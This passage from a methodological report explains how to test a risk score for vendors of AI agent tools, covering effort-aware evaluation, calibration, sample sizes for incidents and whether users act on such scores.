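- reviewing the largest vendors first, by number of tools;
- reviewing the newest vendors first;
- sweeping through the whole list in turn, so that every vendor gets a review on a fixed schedule.

A test should give every method the same number of review hours, not the same number of vendors, because a vendor with 40 tools takes longer to check than a vendor with one. This is called effort-aware evaluation. A method can rank vendors by risk divided by hours, much as Kamei and colleagues' more successful model ranked code changes by risk per line.

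When vendors are ranked by risk per hour of review, calibration affects the order. Suppose Larkfield, the invented vendor, has a 10% risk and takes ten hours to review, while another vendor has a 2% risk and takes one hour. The other vendor should come first, because its risk per hour is 2% and Larkfield's is 1%. If a badly calibrated score puts Larkfield's risk at 60% and the other vendor's at 5%, Larkfield comes first, at 6% per hour against 5%, even though the score ranked the two risks correctly.

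Reviews can also make a score look more accurate than it is. If auditors examine only the vendors with high scores, they will find flaws only there. The tester should have auditors examine a random sample of the other vendors just as thoroughly, without telling the auditors any of the scores.

Finally, the tester has to repeat the whole test after the score becomes public, because published predictions can change the behaviour they predict. Accuracy could drop because vendors have learned to game the score or because vendors with bad scores improved. The tester could check for improvement by seeing whether total incidents fell.

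### How many incidents does the test need?

A first test needs roughly 100 vendors with incidents, and several hundred would be better. The uncertainty in most results depends on the number of these vendors, because vendors without incidents are plentiful. If the true recall is 60%, the estimate from a test with 10 vendors that had incidents would usually fall between 30% and 90%. With 100, the range is about 50% to 70%.

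Calibration needs a similar number of incidents. With 100 incidents, the ratio of actual to forecast incidents is uncertain by about 20% either way. If those 100 are spread evenly over five risk bands, each band has only 20, and its rate is uncertain by more than 40%.

Comparing two methods takes more incidents than evaluating one. Suppose 100 vendors have incidents, and reviewing vendors by score finds 45 of them while reviewing the newest vendors first finds 35. Of these, 25 are found only by score and 15 only by reviewing the newest first. The difference is 10, with a standard error of √(25 + 15), or about 6.3, so chance could easily explain it. With 400 incidents in the same proportions, the difference is 40 and the standard error is about 12.6, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

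The number of vendors needed depends on how often incidents happen. The yearly rates below are assumptions.

| Outcome | Yearly rate | Vendor-years for 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Breakage | 10% | 1,000 |
| Serious vulnerability | 1% | 10,000 |
| Attack | 0.1% | 100,000 |

Testing a breakage score would require following a small share of the registry's roughly 11,900 publishers for a year, and testing a vulnerability score would require following most of them for that long. Testing an attack score would need complete records on every publisher for more than eight years, and by then the tools and the attackers would have changed.

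These figures cover only the test, and training the model requires additional incidents. They also assume that incidents are independent, so a single campaign that compromises 50 vendors should count once. A single vulnerability should also count once, even though it will fall within the horizon of up to 12 monthly forecasts.

### Would anyone act on the score?

A score can pass all these tests and still have no effect on what its users do. Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) deployed a bug prediction algorithm across Google and found no identifiable change in developers' behavior (*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*).

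The algorithm's accuracy may not have been the main problem. Boyter (2015) quotes a later comment by one of the study's researchers, who says the method behind the algorithm did quite well at finding bad code when developers reviewed its results. The researcher thinks automated uses are more promising, such as running the tests most likely to fail first.

Buyers of company ratings seem to have had a similar experience. Forrester's *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (2026) reports that customers now care less about the rating itself and more about how they can use the data behind it to reduce risk.

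For agent tools, the buyer's software could act on the score directly. If the breakage forecast is high, it could do a trial run of the agent's usual tasks before each update. If the vulnerability forecast is high, it could move the vendor up the audit list or remove the tool's access to sensitive data. The validation study could compare incidents and review hours between buyers who use these rules and buyers who don't.
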